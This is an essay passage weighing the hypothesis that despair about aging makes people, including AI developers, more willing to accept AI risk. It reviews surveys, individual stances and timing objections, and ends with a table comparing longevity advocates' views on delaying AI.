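The British futurist David Wood hypothesizes in *Removing the pressure to rush* (2026) that "perceived hopelessness about aging materially increases tolerance for AI risk", and that credible progress against aging reduces this tolerance. People look at decades of research and see little progress. Nobody has reached 120 this century, and the best way to lengthen the lives of ordinary middle-aged mice is still to feed them less, a method known since the 1930s. So people decide that only a superintelligence can solve aging, which gives them a strong motive to ignore warnings that it might kill them. Wood says the familiar figure of 100,000 deaths for each day of delay adds to the pressure to rush.

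Wood's remedy is to test combined treatments on mice. He is the part-time executive director of the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which has tested four treatments together and is now piloting a trial of eight, including clearing worn-out cells and partially reprogramming others. Each treatment repairs some kind of damage that builds up with age. The aim is to at least double the remaining lifespan of ordinary mice treated from 18 months, when they have about a year left. Wood compares this to treating fifty-year-olds who would normally die at about eighty so that they live to 110 on average. The effects of the first four treatments added up but did not reach the target. He thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of data on combinations, which more capable AI would not remove, and he wants today's AI to help analyze the results.

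Wood asks readers to donate to the foundation he runs, so he has a stake in the hypothesis. His evidence is that he has "often heard" people make the argument, and others who discuss AI on forums report the same impression. Nobody seems to have surveyed AI developers on whether the hope of escaping old age makes them accept more risk. The large surveys of AI researchers cover when they expect human-level machines and how likely they think a disaster is, so they provide little evidence about motives.

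Surveys of the public offer little support for the hypothesis. In 2013 the Pew Research Center found that 56 percent of American adults would not want treatments that let them live to 120 or beyond, while 38 percent would. In a 2023 Pew survey, older Americans were more concerned about AI than adults under thirty, although older people have the most to gain from an early cure for aging. Neither survey asked people to weigh the risks of AI against the risk of dying from aging, and AI developers are not typical of the public. But the results suggest that fear of death is not the main influence on public attitudes toward AI.

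Individuals' statements about themselves are mixed. Amodei badly wanted cures but asked for more time. Time reports that Kurzweil's books inspired Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Jan Leike, a leading researcher at Anthropic, to devote their careers to AI, but both have worked on making it safe. Kurzweil, the most hopeful of all about aging, opposed a six-month pause. Wood could answer that Kurzweil's hope rests on AI, while Wood's hypothesis is about progress that doesn't need superintelligence.

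A larger problem is that success against aging could make people either less or more willing to rush toward AI. Someone who rushes toward AI in order to live forever believes that death is very bad, that science can solve it, that he will die if nothing changes, and that superintelligence is his best chance. A good result in mice would weaken the last two beliefs. It would also strengthen the belief that science can solve aging, and it might persuade people who had never thought about it that death is a problem to be solved. Most people now accept old age and so feel no pressure to gamble on AI. If they learned that mice could be rejuvenated but people could not yet be, some might want AI to close the gap. A cheap survey could test this by showing some people a realistic report of such a result and others an unrelated story, then asking both groups how much AI risk they would accept for a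 faster cure.

Timing is another weakness in Wood's argument. He expects success in mice by the end of 2030, more likely in a follow-up than in the present trial. In his illustrative scenario, treatments available by 2035 make people aged sixty and over at least five years younger biologically. The average sixty-year-old's chance of dying during a ten-year delay would then fall from about 15 percent to 10, and the eighty-year-old's from 60 percent to 45. This is a large medical gain, but the eighty-year-old would be nearly as impatient as before. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If he is anywhere near right, developers will make the important decisions before any mouse result can influence them. One forum writer who works on aging and had made much the same argument as Wood admitted that the strategy would probably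 be useless if AGI came within ten years.

That writer's other doubts also apply to Wood. If calming AI developers justifies research on aging, it should also justify research on cancer, which is far better funded and hasn't calmed them. Many more people are building AI than making it safe, so if the hypothesis is wrong, a drug that keeps researchers working for another decade would mostly help AI development.

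Even so, a person who cares about both aging and AI has good reasons to fund work on both. Geroprotectors and damage repair would save lives whatever AI developers think of them, and they would reduce the harm from any delay in AI that governments imposed. Wood presents his projects as a complement to work on alignment, regulation and selective pauses, and says none of that work should be scaled back for their sake. The hypothesis matters only to a donor deciding whether to spend AI safety money on mouse research instead. On present evidence, that donor should not, at least until somebody has asked developers what motivates them.

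Some forum writers instead use the hope of longer life to argue for exempting medical research from a pause on AI. People might accept a pause more readily if they knew work on their diseases would continue. But medical AI can also advance general AI, so a wide exemption might let companies continue much as before by calling their work medical.

### Where the Russian group fits

| Who | Goal | Estimate of AI risk | View of delay | Who bears the risk |
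|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Never to die | Real but outweighed by the benefits | Opposed the 2023 pause | Everyone |
| Effective accelerationists | Growth and more intelligence, with longer life for some | Small or exaggerated | Opposed | Everyone |
| Forum writers who fear the cutoff | To live until superintelligence | Often high | Opposed if it would outlast them | Everyone |
| Istvan | Life extension before AGI | Serious | Wants AGI to come second | Mainly people too old to wait |
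| Wood | Rejuvenation without superintelligence | Serious | Supports selective pauses | Patients in trials, and people who die waiting |
| Amodei | Cures for most major diseases | Serious, but builders can shrink it | Wants a slower pace, rejects a full pause | Everyone |
| Batin and Turchin | Unlimited life | Could kill everyone | Against it in 2012; Turchin later wanted to police AGI | Volunteers in drug trials; everyone if AGI comes |

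Batin and Turchin sound most like accelerationists when they count the deaths in each day of delay. But their 2012 book urged haste because other dangers accumulate in the meantime, and an immortalist can make that argument without being willing to risk death for a chance to defeat it. The book also treats extinction as the end of the reader's own hopes, whereas accelerationists who would take that risk think extinction would only bring forward the death they already expect.

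Their politics are also far from those of effective accelerationism. Verdon's movement grew out of hostility to people who warn of doom, while Turchin has spent most of his working life compiling the ways humanity might end. Andreessen and Verdon distrust anyone who would restrict technology, but Turchin was willing to let the secret service of a nuclear power watch every laboratory on Earth.

Batin is closest to Wood. Both want conventional trials of existing treatments, both complain that donors give up too soon, and a success for either would make waiting for AI easier. Unlike Wood, Batin has never claimed that his trials would make AI developers more careful, and his campaign might even have the opposite effect. For years he has tried to convince people that death is an outrage and that science can end it. Someone who accepts both points but sees no treatment coming might decide to bet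 on AI.

Turchin's backups also separate him from those willing to gamble on AI, since someone who hopes to be revived later can be more patient about it. But Kurzweil has said that he has a cryonics arrangement too, so having backups doesn't fully distinguish the two camps.
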